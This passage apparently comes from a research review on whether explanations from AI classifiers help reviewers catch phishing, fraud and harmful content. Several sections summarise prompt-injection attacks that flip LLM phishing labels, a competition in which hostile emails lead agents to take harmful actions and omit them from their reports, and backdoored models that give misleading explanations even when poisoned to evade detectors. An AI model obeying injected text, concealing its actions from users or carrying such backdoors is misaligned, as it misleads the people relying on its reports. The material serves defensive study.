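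The researchers built 2,000 fake login pages imitating ten well-known brands and put a hostile message in each. They asked four language models whether the pages were phishing. Without the messages, the models had labelled the same pages correctly every time. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
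| Minimal prompt | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Detailed prompt | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| Researchers' defence | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

The defence marks all web content as untrusted, looks up the imitated brand's real domains and checks the format of the output. It also reduced attack success rates from 52.0–77.8 percent to 8.9–48.0 percent on 25 real phishing sites to which the researchers had added hostile messages. However, the weakest model, Gemma, wrongly flagged 25.2 percent of 250 harmless sites with the defence, compared with 6.5 percent with the minimal prompt. All four models date from 2025, so current models may resist these attacks better.

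Koide and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the output was anything other than a valid "phishing" label, including a refusal or a garbled answer. The models also had to give a rationale, which the researchers described but did not score. The most effective messages gave the page an innocent purpose, and the models often accepted that story despite clear signs of phishing. In several other cases, the rationale still mentioned signs of phishing while the rest of the output was corrupted, so someone reading it could have caught an attack that had broken the automated system.

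An explanation that repeats the innocent story may be faithful, because the story did change the label. It is also grounded, because the words are in the page's code. But a reviewer who opens the page may not see those words. Without measuring faithfulness, a tool could show where the cited text appears and warn the reviewer if visitors can't see it.

When the models only had to name the imitated brand from a screenshot, between 2.5 and 12.5 percent of 40 attacks still succeeded. Some answers named a fictitious organisation from the hostile message. That would be a problem for a detector such as PiMRef, which identifies the claimed sender and looks up that organisation's official domains. If it identified the wrong organisation, its explanation would accurately report a comparison with the wrong domains.

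Cues other than instructions can also mislead. Tapwal and colleagues found that a meaningless badge swayed their judges, although they report no confidence intervals for the size of the effect.

Hostile text can also arrive after the first decision, as it might in an appeal. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tested messages written as annotator feedback that disputed correct labels from Qwen3-8B, which was acting as a content-moderation model. The model then had to explain its final decision, and the researchers sorted the explanations by hand. For one kind of feedback, 33.9 percent of the explanations cited a rereading of the post, and only 7.9 percent cited the feedback as the reason the decision had changed. For a stronger kind, tested on a different collection of posts, 60.5 percent cited the feedback.

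This study measured explanations and found that the type of attack can affect how openly a model reports being influenced. It did not score faithfulness, which would require checking each explanation against the cause of the decision. But the post was the same before and after the feedback, so if the label changed, "I read the post again" is unlikely to be the whole reason.

### Agents that hide what they did

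An agent that investigates payments reads text that suspects may have written, such as payment references and messages to the bank. Because the agent can also take actions, an attack in that text could make it do something harmful and leave that out of its report. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested agents against such attacks. Participants attacked 13 leading models working as agents with software tools, computer code or a screen and mouse. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails. The attack succeeded if a hostile email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

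The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates per attempt from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates could make the safest models look safer than they are, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. But participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

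In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the attack also had to make the agent's final reply meet certain criteria, which always included hiding the attack. This is the closest the competition came to measuring explanations, but it did not test whether the replies gave the true reasons for the agents' actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply met the criteria in about 53 percent of those cases, for an overall success rate of 8.5 percent. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its reply met the criteria only 23.7 percent of the time. The other replies failed at least one criterion, which may have given the user a clue.

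A fraud team would need to check more than the agent's report to find such an attack. The log of tool calls records the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues note that these logs are often too long and complex for people to check effectively. Software could at least compare the log with the report and list any action the report leaves out.

The organisers have repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the figures for the 13 models are from one point in time. A newer benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), found that 19.6 percent of attacks on agents succeeded on average when a language model judged the results, and 15.4 percent when fixed rules did. Many of the models it tested were small or old. Its main results cover what the agents did and how well they completed their tasks, not how they explained themselves.

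### Scoring faithfulness before and after an attack

None of these studies measured how faithful the explanations were before and after an attack, and little published work on phishing or fraud seems to do so. It is therefore unknown how often attacks cause the third outcome, in which the label is right but the explanation points to the wrong evidence.

The deletion test could measure this. In the earlier example, the footer explanation of the payroll email had a comprehensiveness of 0.55. If the sender adds a clumsy threat in capital letters, the phishing probability might rise from 0.95 to 0.96 and the explanation might cite the threat. If deleting the threat only lowers the probability back to 0.95, comprehensiveness falls to 0.01, but a test of labels would show no effect.

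A tester could repeat this on several hundred emails and count the four outcomes. Explanations can also change for reasons unrelated to the attack, so the tester should make harmless additions of similar length to the same emails and compare the results. If the explanations became equally unfaithful after these additions, the attack would not be the cause.

### Explanations from a classifier with a backdoor

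The attacks above alter the input to a normal classifier. An attacker who can influence a classifier's training may instead plant a backdoor, which makes it give a chosen label whenever a hidden trigger appears. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the classifier works normally without the trigger. A company that buys a ready-made model might therefore not know that the model has a backdoor.

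In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in small language models to see how they would explain the resulting labels. In the classification tests, the models judged the sentiment of film reviews or the emotion in tweets, and adding the trigger to an input produced the attacker's label at least 95 percent of the time. The researchers then had each model explain its labels for 100 normal inputs and 100 with the trigger by completing a sentence that gave the reason. GPT-4o graded the explanations from 1 to 5. For one kind of trigger in film reviews, the average relevance grade fell from 4.48 to 2.01 and the average coherence grade from 4.06 to 1.90.

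About 17 percent of the explanations for triggered inputs named the trigger as the reason for the label. These explanations identified the true cause, but a grader would mark them down because a meaningless word is a poor reason to call a bleak film review positive. The footer explanation of the payroll email was likewise faithful but unconvincing. Other explanations were more misleading. One mentioned the review's negative words but described its overall tone as suggesting a thought-provoking film, which a hurried reader might accept.

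When Ge and colleagues gave GPT-4o five examples, it could tell explanations for normal inputs from those for triggered inputs with 97.5 percent accuracy. The result is promising, but nearly all the labels for normal inputs were correct, while nearly all those for triggered inputs were wrong. It is hard to write a good explanation of why an obviously negative review is positive, whatever caused the mistake. Comparing the triggered inputs with the classifier's ordinary mistakes would show whether poor explanations are a sign of backdoors or just of wrong labels.

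The researchers also examined attention inside one model. When it explained triggered inputs, its attention was lower on the review and higher on the words it had already written. This is consistent with the model generating a reason to fit a given label instead of drawing on the review, but it is not conclusive, because attention is only a rough guide to which words affect a model's output.

### Instability as a warning sign

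A model that has to justify a label without good evidence may give a different reason each time. Ge and colleagues tested this by generating five explanations for each input and comparing all ten pairs. One measure divided the number of words two explanations shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and the other compared their meanings. Explanations of triggered inputs were less alike than those of normal inputs, and the difference was statistically significant for every classification model.

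A security team could use this check without knowing anything about the trigger. A student project at Texas Christian University suggests that it might also work for phishing. In their poster, *TAED*, Nguyen, Campos and colleagues describe the fidelity and stability of explanations as a reliable signal that someone has manipulated an email. They report that attacks succeeded 59.1 percent of the time against a standard classifier and 7.89 percent against their system. But the system also uses information about the sender's domain, so the improvement can't be credited to the explanations alone. The project merits further research but doesn't yet provide established evidence.

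Unstable explanations can also be harmless. One explanation of a phishing email might cite the domain and the next might cite the deadline, and both could be right. The amount of variation is therefore informative only when compared with the amount for ordinary emails that have the same label.

Stable explanations can be false, too. The filter that relies on the footer might cite the lookalike domain every time, because the domain is the most obvious sign of phishing. An attacker who trained a model to give one fixed explanation for triggered emails would also make its explanations more stable.

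### A score for lost grounding

Liu and Zou tested a cheaper warning sign that needs only one explanation per input. They assumed that the defender can't look inside the classifier and knows nothing about the trigger, but has 256 clean examples and can ask for a one-sentence summary with each label. Their score, Groundedness Drift, measures how little of the summary comes from the input:

Groundedness Drift = 1 − the larger of word overlap and text similarity

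Word overlap is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the input, excluding common words such as "the" and words that appear in almost any explanation. Text similarity compares the summary with each clause of the input, gives more weight to rare words, and keeps the highest score. Both range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a filter labels the payroll email phishing and summarises it as a request for bank details. Four of the summary's five content words occur in the email, so word overlap is 0.80. If text similarity is 0.55, the drift is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. Now suppose the email contains a trigger, and the filter labels it legitimate and summarises it as a pleasant company update. Only one of the summary's four content words occurs in the email, so word overlap is 0.25. If text similarity is 0.10, the drift is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

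The defender sets a separate limit for each label, using the clean examples that received that label. If the defender accepts a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the limit is the score that only 5 percent of those examples exceed. If the limit for "legitimate" were 0.60, the second email would go to a reviewer.

Liu and Zou tested the score on two collections of film reviews and one each of questions, online comments and news articles. They planted four kinds of backdoor in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which gave 40 combinations of dataset, attack and model. Without the check, the attacks succeeded at least 98.7 percent of the time. With it, at most 1.9 percent of attacks succeeded in 37 of the 40 combinations, and 5.6 and 9.8 percent succeeded in two others. The check wrongly flagged at most 3.7 percent of clean inputs.

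The exception was Qwen on news articles when the trigger was a natural-looking passage, where 50.3 percent of the attacks got through. Only 1.0 percent of the same kind of attack got through on Mistral, so the failure seems to depend on how a particular model writes its summaries. In one training run of the Qwen model, averaging the scores of five summaries reduced the rate to 23.7 percent, but false alarms rose to 7.0 percent.

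Checking whether a model's reasoning agreed with its label worked much worse. One such method, adapted from earlier work, missed at least 42 percent of the attacks in every combination and nearly all of them in most combinations. A model with a backdoor can write reasoning that fits the wrong label, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the label is correct.

The check tests for one kind of sabotage and would miss most ordinary errors. On online comments, one of the Qwen models mislabelled about 16 percent of the clean inputs, but the check flagged only 3.5 percent of all clean inputs, so it could have caught at most about a fifth of the mistakes. It would also miss the filter's reliance on the footer, because an explanation that quoted the lookalike domain would be well grounded.

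### When the attacker poisons the explanation too

In those 40 combinations, the attacker tampered only with the labels. Liu and Zou also considered an attacker who knows about the check and trains the model to give a well-grounded explanation along with the wrong label. They tested this attack only with Qwen on news articles.

Groundedness Drift's performance then fell to around chance. The probability that it gave an attacked input a higher score than a clean one ranged from 0.37 to 0.57 across the four kinds of attack, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In three of the four, the attacked inputs tended to look better grounded than the clean ones. Even at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, between 69 and 92 percent of the attacks went undetected.

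Liu and Zou therefore added a second stage for inputs that pass the first:

1. The model gives a label again and quotes up to two passages as evidence. Software confirms that the quotations occur in the input.
2. The model labels each quotation separately and then all of them together, which tests whether they support the label.
3. The model labels the input without the quotations.
4. The model labels up to five parts of the input separately, such as the headline and the opening sentence.

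One of the two scores from this stage is the share of checks that count against the label. Suppose a poisoned model labels an article about football as "science". Four of its five parts get the label "sport", so four checks count against "science". The quotations together still get "science", which counts in the label's favour. Removing them doesn't change the label, which counts against it because the quotations made no difference. Five of the seven checks therefore count against the label, giving a score of about 0.71. The system compares this score with those of clean articles, because removing a quotation often doesn't change their labels either.

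The second stage recovered only part of the loss. The probability of ranking an attacked input above a clean one rose to between 0.63 and 0.67. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, 46 to 63 percent of the attacks still got through, and at 20 percent, 43 to 51 percent did. The second stage can also require up to 12 runs of the model per input.

Suppose a mail filter with the same results handled 10,000 emails, of which 20 contained a trigger. With a 10 percent budget, reviewers would have to examine about 1,000 harmless emails to find 7 to 11 of the 20 attacks. Liu and Zou consider the method suitable for choosing cases for human review, but not for blocking attacks automatically. They did not test it on phishing or fraud data, so the figures for a mail filter could be better or worse.

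Among attacks with at least one valid quotation, 50 to 68 percent still got through at the limits set on the clean examples, so invalid quotations were not the main problem. The compromised model also checks its own evidence, so the same backdoor can affect both the original label and the tests of the evidence for it. A separate model would avoid this but cost more to run, and it could judge only whether the evidence was convincing, not whether the evidence had caused the first model's label.

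A quotation can even include the attacker's own trigger sentence. It would pass the grounding test, because the sentence is in the input, and the support test, because the trigger produces the label by itself. It would also point to the real cause. The automated checks would not flag it, but a reviewer might wonder why an email about payroll contained that sentence.

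## Experiments with people who read the explanations

Researchers usually study how people use explanations by comparing decisions made on similar cases with and without explanations. Participants in these experiments include professional reviewers, volunteers recruited online, and email users who see a warning after clicking a link. A result from one group may not hold for another, because a fraud analyst knows much more about the cases than a volunteer does, and someone working through an inbox may just want to get past the warning.

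### Fraud analysts with real orders

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most resembles the daily work of a fraud team. The researchers worked with an online shop whose classifier gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically approves most orders that score below 500 and declines most that score above 617, and analysts review the rest. The shop's three analysts reviewed past orders under seven conditions, with 500 orders in each.

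In three conditions, the analysts saw explanations from an attribution method (SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter). Each explanation listed the six features with the largest effect on the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Two placebo conditions listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. The analysts saw the attributions as feature scores, so the experiment does not show how they would react to attributions written in sentences.

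The researchers scored the decisions by how much money they cost. With the values they chose, a genuine $100 order is worth $400 to the shop, because the customer may return. Blocking it costs $80 on average, since many customers pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, partly because lax checks attract more fraud. The last column of the table gives these losses as a share of the revenue from perfect decisions. The times include ten minutes for each order that an analyst escalated to a senior colleague.

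| What the analysts saw | Seconds per order | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| The same, with SHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% |
| The same, with LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% |
| The same, with random features | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% |
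| The same, with irrelevant features | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |

The score made the analysts 28 seconds faster per order, and about 22 of those seconds came from escalating fewer orders. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by 16 and 14 seconds. Yet the analysts reported being sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often than with the score alone.

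The analysts worked through the conditions in stages, so practice may explain part of the time they saved with the score. It probably does not explain the later slowdown, because practice should have made them faster.

The share of frauds that analysts caught was about ten percentage points lower with explanations, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference is roughly eight frauds. With so few, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 points. It provides no evidence that these explanations help analysts catch fraud, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The share was just as low when the explanations showed random features, so if the drop was real, the content of the explanations probably did not cause it.

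The analysts noticed that the placebo lists were poor and rated the available information much lower in those conditions, even though they had the same order details and score as before. Their decisions were still about as good as with the real explanations.

### Why the earlier result disappeared

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues had tested the same three explanation methods with the same analysts and shop, and had credited the explanations with a significant increase in accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues made several changes to bring the experiment closer to the real job:

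- Frauds made up 15 percent of the orders, their real share, instead of 50 percent.
- Analysts could escalate an order instead of having to approve or decline it.
- The main measure of correctness was money lost instead of accuracy.
- Each condition had 500 orders instead of 200 or 300.
- The placebo conditions were new.

Because these changes were all made at once, the experiment can't show which of them reversed the conclusion. Measuring financial losses did change the conclusion about the risk score. The score raised accuracy by six points but did not significantly reduce losses, because it mainly helped the analysts avoid blocking genuine orders, and missed frauds cost more than those mistakes. But the new measure can't explain why the explanations no longer helped, since they did not improve accuracy either.

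The different mix of orders does not by itself explain why the earlier benefit from explanations did not recur. Even when the new results are weighted as though half the orders were fraudulent, accuracy is about 69 percent with the score alone and 64 to 65 percent with explanations. The analysts may have behaved differently when fraud was rare or when they could escalate, or the earlier benefit may have been due to chance in a smaller sample.

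In interviews, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also wanted the display to direct them to the relevant parts of the order. Written explanations could provide some of this, but a language model that only turns the six features into sentences would give the analysts more to read and no new information.

### Moderators and highlighted text

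Content moderators' work is more like an email reviewer's, because much of their evidence is in the text itself. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge whether posts broke the platform's rules. Each moderator judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the text of the relevant rule, and 800 with words in the post tagged, for example as the target of an attack or as a dehumanising comparison.

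The moderators spent about 18 seconds on each post. Tags reduced this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent, while the text of the rule made no measurable difference. Nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster with tags, and three, who had all seen the tagged posts first, were slower. In a survey afterwards, 84 percent preferred the tags. Most said they looked at the rule's text only when in doubt.

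Accuracy did not change significantly, even on the posts where the explanation was wrong. One post in ten was harmless but came with an explanation of why it broke the rules, and another one in ten broke the rules but came with the wrong explanation. The result suggests that experienced reviewers are not easily misled when they can check an explanation against a short text. Because the best available model was too unreliable, the researchers took the tags from an existing collection of annotated posts and corrected many of them by hand. The experiment therefore measured the value of mostly correct tags that did not explain any classifier's decisions, so it can't show what happens when an explanation misrepresents a classifier.

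*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a pilot on a live review queue at Google, in which a language model chose keywords to explain its decision and the system highlighted them in the content. Compared with the previous two weeks, the share of harmful items that reviewers caught rose by nine percentage points, and the share of their flags that were correct rose by 11 points. Review time did not change significantly.

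This is the best result for explanations among the experiments with professionals, but the design is weak. The reviewers had volunteered for the feature, and the experiment had no control group during the same two weeks, so easier cases or greater effort could account for part of the improvement. The highlighted keywords probably also showed reviewers that the model had flagged the item as harmful, which may have helped them whether or not the keywords led them to the right evidence.

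### Recognising a faithful explanation

A moderator can check a tag against the post, but the post doesn't show what influenced the classifier. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a thesis at LUT University in Finland, Aziz (2026) tested whether readers can still tell if an explanation reflects that influence. Eight participants each rated 100 hate-speech classifications under four conditions. In one, they saw only the label from the classifier, BERT. In the other three, they saw an explanation from a GPT model that worked alone, had received BERT's label, or had received both the label and SHAP values.

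Participants' ratings of faithfulness barely correlated with the thesis's measure of true faithfulness, with correlations below 0.03 in every case. Adding SHAP values raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale but did not help participants identify the faithful explanations. Trust ratings when the label was wrong were 96 to 98 percent of those when it was right.

To measure true faithfulness, Aziz compared the explanations with words that people had marked as evidence of hate speech, not with what had influenced the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg's rules exclude this comparison as a test of faithfulness. The correlation therefore shows only that the participants' ratings did not track other people's markings. The finding on trust does not depend on that measure, but eight people are too few to represent readers in general.

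*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which compared explanations from different sources. The study showed 125 high-school graduates answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some participants also read R1's own reasoning, while others read a justification by another model, DeepSeek V3, which had not produced the answer. Participants found V3's justifications helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0 percent of cases, compared with 56.5 percent for R1's reasoning.

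The planted-hint experiments showed that R1's reasoning may not be faithful either, and participants may have disliked it simply because it was long or hard to follow. But they rated text from a model that had played no part in the answer as best for understanding the AI.

Peer-reviewed research suggests why. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked people about the supporting details in ChatGPT's answers. Nine participants thought these details somewhat faithfully described how the system had reached its answer. Three others, all knowledgeable about language models, strongly rejected this idea. Palod and colleagues report that *Why would you suggest that?* (2024) found that people who saw explanations one at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. Reviewers also normally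 see only one explanation per case.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the AI's answer. They count decisions as improved only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. In one of their examples, an AI decides whether there is a route through a maze. If it answers "yes" and draws the route, a person can check it in seconds. A list of the features that influenced the AI would not help, because the person would still have to solve the maze.

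Reviewers can sometimes verify one answer but not its opposite. A valid route through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, but an invalid route doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a label of "phishing" is easier to verify than a label of "harmless".

Explanations can help a lot even if reviewers can use them only to confirm correct flags. Suppose a filter flags 100 emails and is right about 70 of them, and an analyst working alone would judge 80 of the 100 correctly. For 50 of the phishing emails, the explanation cites a lookalike domain or other evidence that is easy to check, so the analyst judges all 50 correctly. The analyst judges the other 50 alone and gets 40 right if they are no harder than average. The total is 90, more than the filter or the analyst would get right alone.

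Fok and Weld also describe two ways an explanation can fail even when it accurately describes the AI. The AI may have a believable reason for a wrong answer, as when it labels a film review positive because the opening is enthusiastic, but the critic ends up disliking the film. Or the AI may be right for a bad reason, which can lead a person to reject a correct answer. The footer explanation of the payroll email could fail in the second way.

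They conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single, isolated decision, which would favour the domain explanation of the payroll email. But they accept that faithful explanations can help people learn a system's abilities over time or find its faults.

Fok and Weld classify 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 were failures and three were unclear, with people doing just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The fraud experiment by Jesus and colleagues counts as a failure by this standard, although accuracy increased. The pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, so other experiments would test it better.

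The experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues fits this well, because a list of influential features can't prove that an order is fraudulent. The moderators' results also fit, because the tags at Snapchat didn't only highlight phrases. They also named what each phrase was supposed to be, such as a dehumanising comparison, which a moderator can confirm or reject at a glance. Highlighting is not enough by itself, since several of the failures in the 29 comparisons involved highlighting influential words in fake reviews or toxic comments.

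### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Palod and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most participants could not solve or check. Half the answers participants judged were wrong, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers they accepted.

| What participants read with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
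|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. In their experiments, arguments for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Giving people arguments on both sides increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

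The results support a weaker conclusion. Each condition had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2 and 58.0 percent could easily be due to chance, as could the drop to 46.9 percent. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3 percent, when participants had no explanation. Overall accuracy was 60.4 percent both with R1's reasoning and with arguments on both sides. Even so, it would be easy to test an analyst's card that lists the evidence against a phishing label as well as the evidence for it.

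Evidence that people can check does not always protect them from a model's mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which raters judged whether sentences were factually correct, with different kinds of help from a model. When raters saw the model's judgment, evidence and reasoning, they did significantly worse than without help on sentences the model had got wrong, and reached 84 to 86 percent accuracy on sentences it had got right. Search results alone made no measurable difference in either case, possibly because the raters ignored them.

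Fok and Weld's theory therefore needs the extra condition that people actually check the evidence. Checking was easy for the moderators at Snapchat, who had short posts, rules they knew by heart and years of practice. A reviewer who sees a long email with a confident verdict beside it may accept the evidence without checking it. An attacker could exploit this with the kind of decoy described earlier.

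### Warnings and clicks

Many phishing explanations appear in warnings to email recipients, who then decide whether to continue. Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, compared five kinds of warning, each tested on 150 people. They told participants that they were testing a new email program. The inbox contained two phishing emails and 12 genuine ones. Clicking a link in either phishing email produced a warning, as did clicking the link in one of the genuine emails, to simulate a false alarm.

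Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote two kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations pointed to something suspicious, such as a web address made up of numbers. Counterfactual explanations described what would have made the email safe, such as a link that led where it appeared to lead. The fifth group, whose data came from an earlier study, saw feature-based explanations written by experts.

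The main outcome was how often people continued to the site despite the warning. For the phishing emails, they did so 7.48 percent of the time with Claude's feature-based explanations and 14.62 percent with Llama's, although the paper also gives slightly different figures for this comparison. The paper reports a significant difference among these two groups and the group given the experts' explanations, with a p-value of 0.05. The published statistic corresponds to about 0.053, just above the usual threshold, and no two groups differed significantly from each other.

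Cau and colleagues conclude that Claude can replace human experts without reducing protection. This may be true, but finding no significant difference does not prove it. They would need to decide in advance how much worse a warning could acceptably be, then show that Claude's results stayed within that margin. Researchers had also checked Claude's texts by hand for errors, so the experiment did not test a system that writes warnings unsupervised.

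The difference between the two styles of explanation was not significant either:

| Style, both models combined | Continued to a phishing site | Continued from the genuine email |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 11.03% | 14.06% |
| Counterfactual | 12.04% | 10.00% |

The paper's abstract presents the lower figure for the genuine email as an advantage of counterfactual explanations. But its method section describes a higher rate as better for that email, because the warning was wrong. By that standard, counterfactual explanations did slightly worse on that email.

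Clicks are a poor measure of whether people found the evidence. About nine in ten people obeyed a false warning about the genuine email, roughly as many as obeyed a correct warning. A person who didn't click would count as a success whether they had checked the address or simply become nervous. A frightening but false explanation might reduce clicks further. Cau and colleagues note that participants who avoided the phishing sites often mentioned details from Claude's explanations afterwards, which suggests that they had read them, but they could still have obeyed the warning for another reason.

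Ratings have the same weakness. In *APOLLO* (2024), by Desolda, Greco and Viganò, 20 people rated four warnings written by GPT-4. One warning was about a genuine Facebook email. The system had correctly recognised the email as harmless, but the researchers forced it to write a false explanation. Average ratings for how well people understood the warnings ranged from 4.75 to 4.90 out of 5, including the false one. Average trust ranged from 3.80 to 4.25. The study did not measure what people would do in a real inbox.

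Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, came closer to measuring whether readers find the evidence. After an ordinary detector flags a website, their tool, PhishXplain, uses a small language model to pick up to four suspicious features from a list of 26 and mark them on a screenshot. In an experiment with 150 people, half saw these warnings for four phishing sites and half saw a standard warning with no reasons. Everyone then judged eight new sites without any warnings and explained their judgments.

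People who had seen the explanations judged the four new phishing sites correctly 87 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those who had not. On the four genuine sites, the rates were 74 and 65 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants who had seen explanations also named an average of 7.84 of the ten suspicious features the researchers list across the phishing sites, compared with 5.45 for the others. People who knew little about security improved most.

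The design of the comparison favoured PhishXplain, because the new sites had features similar to those in the warnings and the researchers graded the answers with the same list that the tool uses. The result is still good evidence that specific warnings can teach people what to look for, but it doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful, because the language model isn't given the detector's reasons for flagging the site. This hardly matters for most recipients of phishing emails, who need to recognise the next attack and have no role in improving the detector.

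### What a decisive experiment would measure

Calabrese and colleagues measured speed and reactions to wrong explanations, and Saha Roy and colleagues counted the evidence people found. To settle whether explanations direct reviewers to the right evidence, an experiment would need to measure all three with professional reviewers and a classifier whose reasons are known. Researchers could train a phishing filter to rely on a footer, confirm this by deleting the footer from test emails, and then randomly assign each case one of four treatments: the label alone, an explanation citing the footer, a plausible explanation citing something the filter ignored, or the relevant line highlighted in the email.

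The results should give the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels separately, because an explanation that merely persuades people would raise both. They should also include the time per case, counting any time a senior colleague spends on escalated cases. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that covers part of this. Participants judge whether chatbot replies are toxic, with an existing annotation to guide them. In one condition, they also get a short excerpt and explanation to help them catch mistakes in the annotation.

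The researchers could measure whether reviewers found the evidence by asking them to mark the part of each email that determined whether it should be blocked. The correct answer would be the lookalike domain for the payroll email and the sender's genuine domain for the supplier's invoice, which the filter flagged by mistake. A reviewer who blocked the payroll email because of its deadline would count as having made the right decision without finding the best evidence. The researchers could separately test what reviewers had learned about the filter by asking which label it would give the same email without the footer.

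Such an experiment would have to be large. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 percent in the acceptance of wrong labels, researchers would need about 385 wrongly labelled cases per treatment. If 15 percent of the labels were wrong, that would mean around 2,600 cases per treatment, or more than 40 hours of work at a minute each. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be alike. Adding wrong labels would reduce the work, but reviewers who see many mistakes may become more suspicious than they are in their normal jobs. The researchers could check for this by giving some reviewers a realistic proportion of wrong labels.
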